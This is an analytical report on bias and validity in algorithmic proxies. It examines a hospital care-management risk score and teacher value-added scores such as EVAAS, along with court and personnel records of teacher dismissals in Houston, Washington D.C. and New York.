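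Test results avoid part of this problem, because a high blood sugar reading does not depend on whether a doctor has recorded diabetes. But they exist only for patients who come in and, for blood tests, only when someone orders the test, so they are selective labels. If doctors tested Black patients only when they looked very ill, the averages would exaggerate the gap, and if the sickest Black patients stayed away, the averages would understate it. Blood pressure is less affected, since staff measure it at most clinic visits. Five different measures all showed a gap in the same direction, so diagnosis records are unlikely to have created it, though its exact size remains uncertain.

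Even with a perfect measure of need, the hospital would not know who would benefit from the programme. A patient with five well-controlled conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than a patient with two untreated ones. Rode and Leida (2020) make a similar point in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, about a competing score sold by their employer, the consulting firm Milliman. They suggest that users check whether a high score comes from a single severe condition, such as haemophilia, and whether the patient's conditions are already being managed.

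Uncontrolled blood pressure or blood sugar is probably a better guide to who would benefit than a count of diagnoses, because extra care might bring it down. But the audit could use these measures only because the programme had no large effect on them within the year. That may just reflect how few patients joined. The audit was not designed to test whether those who did became healthier, which would take a trial of care management.

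### Evidence from other patients

The audit covered a single hospital, but the manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues do not give the number of Black patients in that dataset, so readers cannot calculate the gap per person. The result shows that the score understated Black patients' illness well beyond one hospital, which weakens Optum's later complaint about a single customer. The analysis does not establish how many other customers used the score to choose patients for extra care.

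*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used a nationally representative American survey. Care management models trained on the survey's spending data were also racially biased.

Rode and Leida found no such bias in two of Milliman's scores, both of which predict costs. They scored Medicare patients on their 2016 claims and counted their chronic conditions in 2017, comparing 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3 percent of one score, White patients had 21.7 conditions and Black patients 21.5. On the other score, both groups had 22.1. (These counts come from a broader list of conditions than the hospital audit used.)

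Milliman had a commercial interest in this result. The test also missed any illness that no doctor had recorded, because both the scores and the measure of illness came from diagnoses in insurance claims. Rode and Leida acknowledge this limitation, and they had no medical test results to check against.

Still, a cost score might do better here because Milliman's models do not use past costs and make little use of past procedures. Rode and Leida think this helped, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues offer some support. Their cost model found more of the sickest patients once they removed past spending and demographic details.

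Spending in the age-matched Medicare sample also differed from what Obermeyer and colleagues found. Black patients had 9.4 conditions on average and White patients 9.3, but Black patients cost more, at $978 a month against $915. These crude averages show no sign of the shortfall in spending on Black patients that Obermeyer and colleagues reported. A model trained on costs can learn a racial gap in spending only if the data contain one, so the size of the bias probably varies between groups of patients.

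Few later audits help show how common the problem is, because Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, Mhasawade and colleagues, and Modenesi and colleagues all used the synthetic records from the original hospital. Some health systems have begun to examine their own tools. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a two-year effort at UC Davis Health to check a score that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits instead of costs. This label also depends on how people use care, but it may have the opposite effect on Black patients, who averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year in the 2019 audit, compared with 0.19 for White patients.

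A federal evidence review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, searched the wider literature on algorithms in health care. Of 11,500 search results, 58 studies met its criteria. Seventeen of those examined how an algorithm affected racial and ethnic disparities, and the other 41 dealt only with ways of reducing bias.

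## Tests of whether value-added scores measure teaching

Researchers can't look up a teacher's effect on a class in any record, so they test predictions that should hold if value-added scores are right, such as how a grade's results should change when a high-scoring teacher arrives. Some of these studies examine whether the scores capture teachers' effects on test results, and others examine whether the teachers who raise test results also help their pupils in other ways.

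### From test results to a score

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, set out a calculation close to the one many school districts use. It treats a pupil's result as a sum:

test score = part predicted from earlier scores and characteristics + teacher's effect + class shock + pupil noise

A class shock is anything besides the teacher that affects the whole class that year, such as a dog barking outside on the day of the test. Pupil noise is anything particular to one child, such as a headache or a lucky guess. Researchers scale all scores so that the standard deviation among pupils, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1.

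The analyst predicts each pupil's score from the previous year's results and from details such as age and absences, subtracts the prediction, and averages what remains over the class. This average still contains the class shock and some pupil noise. The analyst therefore multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, which pulls it towards zero, the score of an average teacher. Statisticians call this step shrinkage. The multiplier is the score's reliability:

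reliability = variance of true teacher effects / (variance of true teacher effects + variance of the error in the class average)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 for true teacher effects and 0.8 for pupil noise, and the class has 25 pupils. If we ignore shocks that affect the whole class, the reliability is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0256), or about 0.47. If the class finishes 0.20 below its prediction, the teacher's estimated effect is 0.47 × −0.20, or about −0.09.

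That result would put the teacher in roughly the lowest fifth. But if effects and errors both follow a bell curve, the teacher has about a one in five chance of being better than average. Three years of classes would raise the reliability to about 0.73. Class shocks with a standard deviation of 0.08 would lower the one-year reliability to 0.41.

### How EVAAS turns a score into a rating

Houston based its ratings on an index, calculated by dividing each EVAAS score by its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the score. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, issued in the teachers' lawsuit, describes this calculation.

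| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

The standard error shrinks as the number of pupils grows, so a teacher's rating depends on how many pupils are counted as well as on their progress. Suppose two teachers' pupils finish 0.18 below prediction on average, with the same pupil noise as before. The teacher with 16 pupils has a standard error of 0.2 and an index of −0.9, which means no detectable difference. The teacher with 100 pupils has a standard error of 0.08 and an index of −2.25, which is rated "well below". EVAAS's own shrinkage would pull the first teacher's score even closer to the average.

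The index is a reasonable measure of how sure anyone can be that a teacher differs from the average, but a poor measure of how good the teacher is. A third teacher, whose 16 pupils finished 0.35 below prediction, would have an index of −1.75. That is a better rating than that of the teacher with 100 pupils, whose shortfall was about half as large.

Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined Houston's data as an expert witness for the teachers. Teachers with few pupils in the calculation were "overwhelmingly" likely to land in the middle category, according to *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, a VAMboozled! post by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, the teachers' other expert. Rothstein also concluded that EVAAS overstated its precision and so labelled too many teachers as different from the average. The cut-offs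 are also arbitrary. Rothstein saw no meaningful difference between an index of −2.01 and one of −1.99, though they fall in different categories.

### A test using future teachers

Schools rarely assign pupils to classes at random. Parents ask for particular teachers, and principals send certain children to teachers known to handle them well. The model can allow for earlier test scores, but much of what guides these choices is not in the data. If a teacher gets pupils with the same unrecorded advantage every year, the advantage will look like good teaching.

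Rothstein's *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010) used three common value-added models to estimate fifth-grade teachers' "effects" on their pupils' fourth-grade gains in North Carolina. A fifth-grade teacher cannot influence what pupils learned in fourth grade, so the estimates should have been zero. They were large, because pupils in different fifth-grade classes had already been progressing differently.

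The test shows that schools sort pupils, but not how much the sorting distorts teachers' scores. Chetty and colleagues found the same kind of sorting in their own data. They also point out that teachers' scores hardly changed when Rothstein added pupils' results from two years earlier to the model. In correspondence they quote, Rothstein agreed that sorting on recorded characteristics alone would cause too little bias to matter, but added that "the worrying scenario is selection on unobservables", meaning sorting on characteristics that the data don't record.

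### Random assignment in six districts

A lottery removes that worry because it balances unrecorded characteristics as well as recorded ones. In *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) used a lottery in six school districts, including New York, Dallas and Memphis, with funding from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. They first rated mathematics and English teachers in grades 4 to 8 using data from the 2009–10 school year, when schools had assigned pupils in the usual way. The rating combined value-added, classroom observations and pupil surveys, with the most weight on value-added.

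For the following year, schools drew up class lists, and the researchers randomly assigned them among teachers of the same grade and subject in the same school. The random assignment included 1,181 teachers. If the ratings were right on average, a teacher rated 0.1 higher would produce results 0.1 higher, so a graph of results against ratings would have a slope of 1.

The share of pupils who stayed all year with the teacher the lottery had assigned them ranged from 66 percent in Dallas to 27 percent in Memphis. Those who moved were probably not a random group, so Kane and colleagues relied only on the original assignments. For each extra point on the assigned teacher's rating, the rating of the teacher pupils actually had rose by only 0.29 points. Kane and colleagues divided the rise in pupils' results per point of the assigned teacher's rating by this figure.

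The resulting slope was 0.955, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.20. It was 1.04 in mathematics and 0.70 in English, though the interval for English ran from 0.28 to 1.11. For ratings that used value-added without the observations and surveys, the slope was 1.15, also not significantly different from 1.

These results depend on how the analyst calculates the ratings. When Kane and colleagues did not adjust for pupils' earlier scores and characteristics, the slope was 0.23, so the ratings exaggerated the differences between teachers more than fourfold. Without shrinkage, the slope was 0.43, close to the 0.47 in the worked example. They note that many districts and states skip shrinkage. This does not change the order of teachers who share a test, but it can change the order when a district ranks mathematics and English teachers together, because English scores are noisier.

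The experiment could not settle whether to adjust scores for pupils' poverty and race. The part of teachers' scores that this adjustment removes did not predict results after the lottery, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that that part reflected real teaching. Some people think it is unfair to blame teachers for the effects of poverty, while others object that adjusting for it sets lower expectations for poor children. Florida banned the use of either characteristic in its models.

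The lottery also left out the teachers for whom sorting is likely to matter most. A group could take part only if the principal thought every teacher in it could teach any of the classes, which tends to exclude specialists. In Denver, some groups could not follow the assignments because only some of their teachers were certified to teach Spanish-speaking pupils. Kane and colleagues compared teachers only within schools, whereas districts also use the scores to compare teachers across schools. The researchers also warn that some teachers in the lowest tenth achieved larger gains than teachers with higher ratings.

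### What happens when teachers move

Chetty and colleagues had a far larger sample, with about 18 million test results from New York City between 1989 and 2009. They used ordinary staff turnover instead of a lottery. For example, when one of a grade's three teachers leaves and the replacement's score is 0.3 higher, the average result for the whole grade should rise by 0.1 if the scores are right. The way the principal divides pupils among the three classes does not affect this comparison, because it uses the whole grade's average from one year to the next.

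Pupils' results changed by 0.974 points for each point of change predicted from the scores. Chetty and colleagues call the 2.6 percent shortfall *forecast bias*, and the upper end of their confidence interval was 9.1 percent. They also linked pupils to their parents' tax records and found that leaving out family income, home ownership and similar details caused a bias of about 0.2 percent.

Adjusting for pupils' earlier results was essential to keeping bias low. A model that adjusted only for each pupil's previous mathematics and English scores had a forecast bias of about 5 percent, while one that used all the other variables but not previous scores had a bias of 45 percent. This is somewhat reassuring about EVAAS, which relies on pupils' test histories, although the study did not test EVAAS itself.

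Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and found a nearly identical slope, 1.03. Rothstein then looked at the same pupils' results from the year before. A new fourth-grade teacher cannot change how pupils did in third grade, so the slope for these earlier results should have been zero, but it was 0.144. Grades that gained teachers with higher value-added scores also seemed to be getting better-prepared pupils, so some of the improvement was not due to the teachers. Rothstein's preferred estimate of the true slope is about 0.85.

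Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) dispute this in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*. They argue that the test can fail even when nobody has sorted the pupils, because a teacher's score is itself calculated from past results. Suppose a teacher moves from third to fourth grade along with some of the class. A good year in third grade then raises both the teacher's score and the pupils' earlier results. When Chetty and colleagues excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the slope on earlier results in New York fell from 0.171 to 0.052, which is not significantly different from zero. The main estimate did not change significantly.

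In *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014) reached the same conclusion with data from a third school system. Rothstein answers that the problem also appears when he replaces earlier test results with family characteristics, such as eligibility for free school lunches. Those characteristics play no part in the mechanical link. Chetty and colleagues respond that they found no such pattern with parents' incomes in New York.

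The two sides also disagree about teachers with no score from other years, who account for 16 percent of the New York observations. Chetty and colleagues left these teachers' classes out of the main analysis. Rothstein included them by assuming a score for the teacher, which lowered the slope in North Carolina to 0.90. Chetty and colleagues say the assumed scores introduce errors, and that the slope was 0.99 in New York grades where every teacher had a score.

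The dispute is narrower than its tone suggests. By Chetty and colleagues' reckoning, the New York, North Carolina and Los Angeles studies all attribute at least 86 percent of the difference in scores to the teachers' own effects on test results. Los Angeles also fills a gap left by the lottery, since a later version of that study, *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, reports that scores earned at one school correctly forecast teachers' effects at another, even where pupils' average results were very different. Rothstein testified in the Houston case that there was "pretty good evidence" linking EVAAS scores to teachers' effects on standardised tests, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted. (The Houston district had hired Friedman as an expert on the other side.)

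### Accurate on average and wrong about a teacher

A slope near 1 means that the scores are right on average across many teachers, but individual teachers' scores can still be wrong. For example, a school might always give its most restless pupils to the same teacher because that teacher copes with them best. If the records do not show which pupils are restless, that teacher's score will be too low every year, and more years of data will not correct it. Chetty and colleagues call this *teacher-level bias*.

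If these lasting errors are unrelated to true teacher effects, a slope of 0.85 implies that the variance of the errors is about 18 percent of the variance of the true effects (1/0.85 − 1). If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the worked example, a typical error would be about 0.06. Rothstein puts the plausible range for the variance ratio at 10 to 35 percent. The upper figure assumes that the scores tend to underrate better teachers, in which case a test of averages would miss some of the error.

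In 2013 Chetty and colleagues thought lasting errors unlikely if forecasts were accurate, because the errors would have to cancel out exactly. They were more cautious in their 2017 reply, writing that their method gives no estimate of teacher-level bias, which could even be larger than Rothstein suggests, and that future studies should measure it directly. A district can use the estimates of forecast bias to judge whether replacing many low-scoring teachers would raise results. For a single teacher facing dismissal, teacher-level bias is more relevant, and these studies did not measure it.

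According to VAMboozled!, Houston teachers whose pupils were still learning English or often changed schools were less likely to score well on EVAAS. The data could not show whether these teachers taught less effectively or the model was unfair to them. In some grades and subjects, teachers whose pupils already had very high scores rarely earned a high rating. Rothstein attributed this to tests with too low a ceiling to register further progress.

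### Changes from year to year and from test to test

Even an unbiased score can vary a lot from year to year. In elementary-school mathematics, Chetty and colleagues found that the reliability of one year's results was 0.43 for predicting the next year's results and 0.25 for predicting results seven years later. The decline suggests that teachers' effectiveness itself changes over time, so adding old classes to the calculation helps less than the worked example implies.

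Kane and colleagues found similar instability. To predict a mathematics teacher's value-added in another year, they had to multiply the current figure by 0.40 in elementary school and 0.51 in grades 6 to 8. For English, the multipliers were 0.35 and 0.12, so a single year's score for an English teacher in grades 6 to 8 is of very little use in predicting another year's. Rothstein judged EVAAS especially volatile, above all in grades 3 and 4, where pupils have few earlier results.

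A teacher's ranking also depends on the choice of model. According to VAMboozled!, Rothstein ran a different value-added model on Houston's data and got "quite different rankings and scores". *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) ranks teachers by several methods. In one comparison, 253 teachers were in the first fifth under plain least-squares estimates but in the second fifth under a method that shrinks the estimates. The paper also estimates a lasting effect for each pupil. Demographic details accounted for only 21 percent of the variation in these effects, so adjusting for demographics would miss most of the differences between pupils.

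Kane and colleagues also gave some of the pupils in their lottery two more tests, one of conceptual understanding in mathematics and one that required short written answers about reading passages. For each point that a teacher's rating predicted pupils would gain on the state test, their results on these tests rose by only 0.7 of a point.

*Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2019) used the same lottery and found that teachers differed greatly in their effects on open-ended tasks, but that these effects were only weakly related to their value-added scores. The two findings are compatible because students of teachers with high scores did better on the other tests on average, even though many individual teachers were much better at raising results on one kind of test than the other.

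### What tests leave out

Kraft also examined pupils' effort in class, perseverance and belief that ability can grow. Teachers had large effects on these outcomes as well, and value-added scores again only weakly predicted those effects.

In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), Kirabo Jackson studied ninth-graders in North Carolina, using absences, suspensions, course grades and repeated years as signs of skills that tests do not capture. Teachers' effects on this behaviour were only weakly correlated with their effects on test scores, and the behaviour effects better predicted whether pupils finished high school. Using both kinds of effect, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run influence as with test-score effects alone.

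In *The Multidimensional Impact of Teachers on Students* (2023), Nathan Petek and Nolan Pope found a similar result among more than a million pupils in Los Angeles. The two kinds of effect were again weakly correlated, and both influenced how pupils did in high school. In a simulation, removing teachers based on both measures produced gains in most long-term outcomes that were over 50 percent larger than those from removing teachers based on test scores alone.

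So a district that judges teachers only by test results will overlook some who do a great deal for their pupils. Test results are still of some use. In a companion to their study of bias, Chetty and colleagues followed New York pupils into adulthood. Having a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation higher for one year raised college attendance at age 20 by about 0.8 percentage points and earnings at age 28 by about 1.3 percent, or $286 a year. If these estimates are right, teachers who raise test scores also tend to improve later outcomes that parents and pupils care about.

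Rothstein doubts that the estimated long-run effects of teachers with high value-added scores are caused by their teaching. In North Carolina, controlling for differences between teachers' pupils reduced the estimates by 33 to 80 percent, depending on the outcome. In the analysis based on staff turnover, none of the estimates with controls differed significantly from zero. Chetty and colleagues reply that Rothstein's controls remove part of the teachers' real effect, and that the North Carolina sample is too small to rule out effects larger than those in New York. They acknowledge that their own comparison of pupils with similar records relies on "a very strong assumption", but say that their analysis of staff turnover in New York gives similar results for college attendance.

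Xie (2025), in *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions*, proves that in large samples, shrinking value-added scores corrects the bias that noise in the scores would otherwise cause in their estimated link to later outcomes. Researchers had been unsure whether shrinking would distort that estimate. The proof concerns only noise, so it does not settle the dispute over which pupils each teacher gets.

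Teachers may change how they teach once their jobs depend on the scores, and Chetty and colleagues caution that high stakes could make value-added a worse measure. Both of the Houston teachers' experts were concerned that the scores rewarded teachers who prepared pupils for the end-of-year test over equally good teachers who spent the time on other kinds of learning. If enough teachers shift their time to test preparation, the link between high scores and pupils' later success could weaken.

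### Advice from professional bodies

In a 2014 statement on value-added models, the American Statistical Association cautioned that the models typically measure correlation rather than causation and do not directly measure what teachers contribute beyond test scores. It also noted that most studies attribute 1 to 14 percent of the variability in test scores to teachers, and that most opportunities for improvement lie in the wider school system.

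Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff responded that recent experiments and studies of staff turnover had gone beyond correlation. Later evidence mostly supports them about averages. The association's percentages are also easy to misread. In the worked example, teachers account for only about 2 percent of the variance in pupils' scores, but replacing an average teacher with one who is a standard deviation better would still raise a whole class's scores by 0.15 pupil-level standard deviations.

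A 2015 statement from the American Educational Research Association placed more responsibility on school districts. As VAMboozled! quotes it, a district that sorts teachers into performance levels should report how accurate the sorting is and keep checking the effects of using the scores, including unintended ones. Houston admitted during the lawsuit that it had never verified or audited its EVAAS scores, or paid anyone else to do so.

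## Court and personnel records on the dismissed teachers

In October 2012, during its second school year of using EVAAS scores, the Houston school district added low scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract, in the words "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data". The fullest account of what followed is the ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), which draws on the district's policies, board reports and letters to teachers. The list formally covered only fixed-term contracts, but the district also cited the new reason when it moved to terminate teachers on continuing contracts, which have no end date and which the district could end only for good cause.

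In the same year, the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The school board's monitoring reports defined ineffective teachers as those with an EVAAS result of −2 or lower. Because this definition relied only on the proxy, the reports counted a good teacher with a score that low as ineffective. The district also judged principals and other administrators partly on whether it met the 15 percent goal.

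Pupils' results officially counted for 50 percent of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30 percent in 2014–15. Ratings of teaching practice and professional conduct made up the rest. The teachers alleged that the district required supervisors to bring their ratings of teaching practice into line with EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the court found a genuine dispute of fact. If the allegation was true, a supervisor who thought well of a teacher with a misleadingly low score would have had to lower the rating to match, so the rating could not have shown that the score was misleading.

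### How many teachers left Houston

The district reported that 20.3 percent of its ineffective teachers "exited" in 2011–12, 24.4 percent in 2012–13 and 25.0 percent in 2013–14. Even in the last of these years it kept three-quarters of them, against a target of 15 percent. The ruling does not give the number of teachers behind these percentages or the rate at which other teachers left. Some of the ineffective teachers would have retired or moved away whatever their scores, so the percentages include more than dismissals.

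Zeph Capo, the president of the Houston Federation of Teachers, reviewed district documents, including a list headed "Status of Low Three-year EVAAS Teachers". He identified twelve union members whose continuing contracts the district had ended over low scores between 2012 and 2014. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without termination proceedings. The district confirmed that four of them had received letters saying that the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them because of their pupils' lack of progress, their value-added scores or both.

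In 2012 and 2013 the district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers. It had proposed to dismiss them or not renew their contracts for poor performance and their pupils' lack of progress.

The district said it had never terminated a teacher solely because of low scores, but the court concluded that the record indicated otherwise. Texas law entitles a teacher facing termination to a hearing, where the teacher can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. Because the twelve left before a hearing, no examiner weighed the evidence about their teaching. The records show that people lost their jobs because of low scores, but they don't show whether those people taught badly.

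### What the court decided in May 2017

The teachers asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas to stop Houston's school district from using EVAAS scores to end contracts. Because they did not seek compensation, they had to show only a realistic threat to their jobs, and Judge Stephen Smith did not have to decide whether the district had wronged any particular teacher. The district had asked for summary judgment before trial, so Smith had to read the evidence in the teachers' favour and decide whether any of their claims could go forward.

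The one claim that survived rested on the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires a public employer to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a job to which someone has a legal right. Federal courts in the region had long required school districts to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. Houston's teachers could not show errors because SAS withheld its algorithm from them and from the district as a trade secret. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores. Rothstein, the teachers' expert, had also tried and failed, despite having far more access to the computer code than any teacher.

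A teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district told staff that changing one teacher's information would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's results. Smith inferred that nobody could verify a single score without the data behind all of them.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers dismissed after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers had the stronger argument in one respect. Drug tests detect a physical substance by a widely accepted method, whereas EVAAS was supposed to measure something intangible by a new method that experts disputed. The district replied that a hearing officer could treat the score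 as just one factor. Smith wrote that, given the district's official goal of removing 85 percent of low scorers, it "beggars belief" that an officer would feel free to ignore the score.

The teachers also claimed that the scores had no rational relationship to the district's aim of putting an effective teacher in every classroom, but this claim failed. Courts ask only whether a policy could plausibly advance a legitimate purpose, and a policy can pass this test even if it works poorly. Teachers in Florida and Tennessee had already lost three similar cases. In one, a Tennessee court accepted ratings with a 68 percent confidence level (a margin of about one standard error), partly because a civil trial requires a probability of only just over half. Rothstein had also conceded that EVAAS scores were correlated with teachers' effects on standardised tests. Smith ruled that the claim would fail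 even if all the teachers' criticisms of EVAAS were correct. The teachers' claims that the policy was too vague and that it denied them equal protection also failed.

In a footnote, Smith explained that an "accurate" score, for the first claim, was one that SAS had calculated correctly from the right data by its own method (whether SAS calculated Y correctly). Whether such a score measured a teacher's effectiveness was a separate question (how far Y differs from Y*). The teachers won on the first question because they had no means of checking the calculation. On the second, the court decided only that a government may lawfully use a measure that might be poor. The court did not find that EVAAS mismeasured teaching or that SAS had miscalculated anyone's score.

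In 2015 a New Mexico state court suspended all consequences for individual teachers under the state's value-added system, according to Amrein-Beardsley in *New Mexico's Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston's Precedent-Setting Ruling*. The suspension was to last until the state could show that the system was reliable, fair and valid, meaning that its scores measured what they were supposed to. Two years later the court had not yet held the trial at which the state was to present its case.

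### The settlement

The Houston case ended in October 2017 without a trial. *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, sets out the terms. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher while the teacher could not independently test or challenge the score. It also agreed to set up a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. Capo said the settlement ended dismissals over value-added scores in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it.

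Teachers' unions had filed more than a dozen such lawsuits around the country at about the same time. *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit* (Paige and Amrein-Beardsley, 2020) describes the Houston ruling as a significant departure because earlier challenges in federal court had failed. But the settlement deals with secrecy, not validity. A district could satisfy it with a formula simple enough for teachers to check by hand, even if that formula measured teaching worse than EVAAS did because it adjusted less well for pupils' starting points.

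### Dismissals and errors in Washington, D.C.

The public schools in Washington, D.C. introduced the IMPACT evaluation system in 2009. For general teachers in grades 4 to 8, an individual value-added score made up half of the rating. In the summer of 2010 the school system fired 165 teachers, but The Hechinger Report's *Accountable to whom* reports that only 26 of them had individual value-added scores. The rest were dismissed on other measures. Another 737 teachers were rated "minimally effective" and had a year to improve or face dismissal.

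Outsiders could not check the calculations at the time because the school system had not released a technical report on the ratings, according to The Hechinger Report's *Were some D.C. teacher dismissals based on flawed calculations*. The firings continued, and Brown (2012) reported in *98 D.C. teachers fired for poor performance* that the 2012 total was about half that of 2011 and less than 3 percent of the city's teachers. Most teachers had no value-added score, so these totals are weak evidence of how many dismissals depended on one.

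The best-known case is Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher at MacFarland Middle School. In May 2011 an assistant principal wrote that it was "a pleasure" to visit her classroom, and other observers also gave her good ratings. Two months later the school system fired her because her pupils' reading and mathematics scores had not grown as predicted. These details come from the Washington Post's report, which Whatley quoted for the education advocacy group 50CAN.

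More than half of Wysocki's pupils had come from an elementary school that was under investigation for an unusually high number of erasures on its tests, a possible sign that staff had corrected pupils' answers. Wysocki said some children who had scored "advanced" the year before arrived unable to read. Loewus (2012), in *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense*, had warned the previous summer that the city was calculating value-added scores from the results of 100 schools still under investigation for cheating.

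Inflated scores from an earlier year can lower the next teacher's value-added rating because the model uses them to predict pupils' results. Suppose half of a class arrives with scores inflated by 0.4 standard deviations, and the model raises a pupil's predicted result by 0.7 standard deviations for each standard deviation on the earlier test. The average prediction for the class is then 0.14 standard deviations too high, and the teacher appears to have held the pupils back by that amount. In the previous section's worked example, 0.15 separated an average teacher from one a full standard deviation worse. The new teacher would be blamed for another school's error, which would affect only teachers who received that school's pupils.

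Wysocki appealed and lost. Jason Kamras, the official who created IMPACT, said that such a wide gap between observations and value-added was "quite rare" and did not necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong. He is right in principle, since observers can overrate a teacher. There is good reason to suspect that the dismissal was wrongful, but the reports do not prove it or establish that anyone had altered the earlier scores of Wysocki's own pupils.

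*D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reported that mistakes by the contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, affected the 2012–13 scores of 44 of the 440 teachers with value-added ratings. Half of the 44 received a lower rating than they should have, and half a higher one. The school system had fired one teacher as a result and said it was trying to reinstate that person. The dismissal was plainly unwarranted, but it was caused by miscalculated scores, the risk that concerned the judge in Houston. Even a perfect calculation would have left open whether the scores measured good teaching.

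Teachers who appealed could not easily raise that broader question. In *Joanne Taylor Cotten v. DCPS* (2017), an administrative judge at the D.C. Office of Employee Appeals ruled that the office could consider only whether the school system had followed the IMPACT process it set at the start of the year. An employee could therefore win by showing that a supervisor had skipped a step, but the office could not consider whether the process measured the right thing.

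After complaints from teachers, District of Columbia Public Schools cut the weight of individual value-added from 50 to 35 percent. In its guide, the school system still called value-added the fairest and most accurate way to capture a teacher's impact, but acknowledged that it "does not reflect everything your students have learned". The school system added assessments that teachers carried out themselves to cover some of what value-added missed.

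### A rating overturned in New York

A New York court looked more closely at a teacher's score, in a case that involved no dismissal. The state gave Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck on Long Island, a growth score of 1 out of 20 for 2013–14, which rated her "ineffective" on one component of her annual evaluation. Her score the year before was 14. Her lawyer said that her pupils' test results were virtually identical in the two years, according to Newsday's *Nassau judge vacates teacher's rating based on test scores*.

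NYSSBA's *L.I. teacher's lawsuit on evaluation rating is microcosm of issues of APPR* (2015) quotes the response of the state's lawyer, who argued that the score was rational because Lederman's pupils had done worse than 98 percent of similar pupils across the state. The two sides could both have had their facts right. The two years' results came from different children, and if the second class arrived with higher scores than the first, finishing at the same level would count as less growth. It is therefore unclear whether the fall in Lederman's score from 14 to 1 reflected any change in the teaching.

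In May 2016 Justice Roger McDonough threw out the score as "indisputably arbitrary and capricious". He found convincing evidence of bias in the state's measure, including the disproportionate effect of small classes and high-performing pupils on Lederman's ratings, according to NYSUT's *Union to continue fight for meaningful evaluation system* (2016). Rothstein had raised the same concern about high-scoring pupils in Houston. McDonough also criticised the state's use of a fixed bell curve, which gives some teachers low scores however well they all teach.

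This was much closer to a finding of mismeasurement than anything in the Houston ruling. But McDonough declined to rule on growth scores in general or to prescribe another method (Woodruff, 2016, *Court rules in favor of teacher who challenged APPR score*), and the decision covers one teacher's score in one year.

### Checking the claim of "unwarranted firing"

Guerdan and colleagues cite none of these records for their claim of unwarranted firing, only the simulation by Chalfin and colleagues. They also misdescribe that paper in an appendix, where they list it under hiring and call value-added a proxy "used for educator hiring". The teacher half of the paper is about whom to keep after a probationary period. Chalfin and colleagues did not try to predict who would be a good teacher at the point of hiring, because the information available then reveals very little about that.

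In the hiring half of the paper, Chalfin and colleagues used the application records of 1,949 police officers hired in Philadelphia between 1991 and 1998 to predict which of them would be involved in shootings or accused of abuse. Replacing the riskiest tenth with officers from the middle of the range would have reduced shootings by 4.8 percent (confidence interval 0.2 to 8.8 percent).

Two of the biases that Guerdan and colleagues attribute to the teacher scores are easier to find in the police half. One is the selective labels problem, since Chalfin and colleagues had outcomes only for applicants the department had hired. The other comes from the misconduct records, many of which, they acknowledge in their supplemental appendix, are unconfirmed allegations. If members of the public complain about some kinds of officer more readily than others, the model will misjudge the officers' risk.

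Chalfin and colleagues estimate that pupils whose teachers were replaced would gain about 0.17 standard deviations in mathematics, ten times the average gain over all pupils. Using the model instead of principals' ratings to choose which teachers to replace would raise the average over all pupils by 0.0072 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.0057 in English. They roughly calculate that the policy would be two or three times as cost-effective as cutting class sizes by a third, even after allowing for a 6 percent rise in teachers' pay. But because they measured gains only in test scores, they could not have detected the wrongful dismissal of a teacher who taught well in other ways.

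Better evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. Houston pushed out teachers over their scores. Washington's school system fired at least one person because of a miscalculated score and another, Wysocki, whose score was suspect. Some of the other dismissals were probably mistaken too, because the scores are noisy. With the class size and noise in the earlier worked example, a teacher with an index of exactly −2 has about a 9 percent chance of being better than average at raising test scores. A district that dismissed many teachers near that cut-off would probably lose some good ones, but no one could identify them from personnel records.

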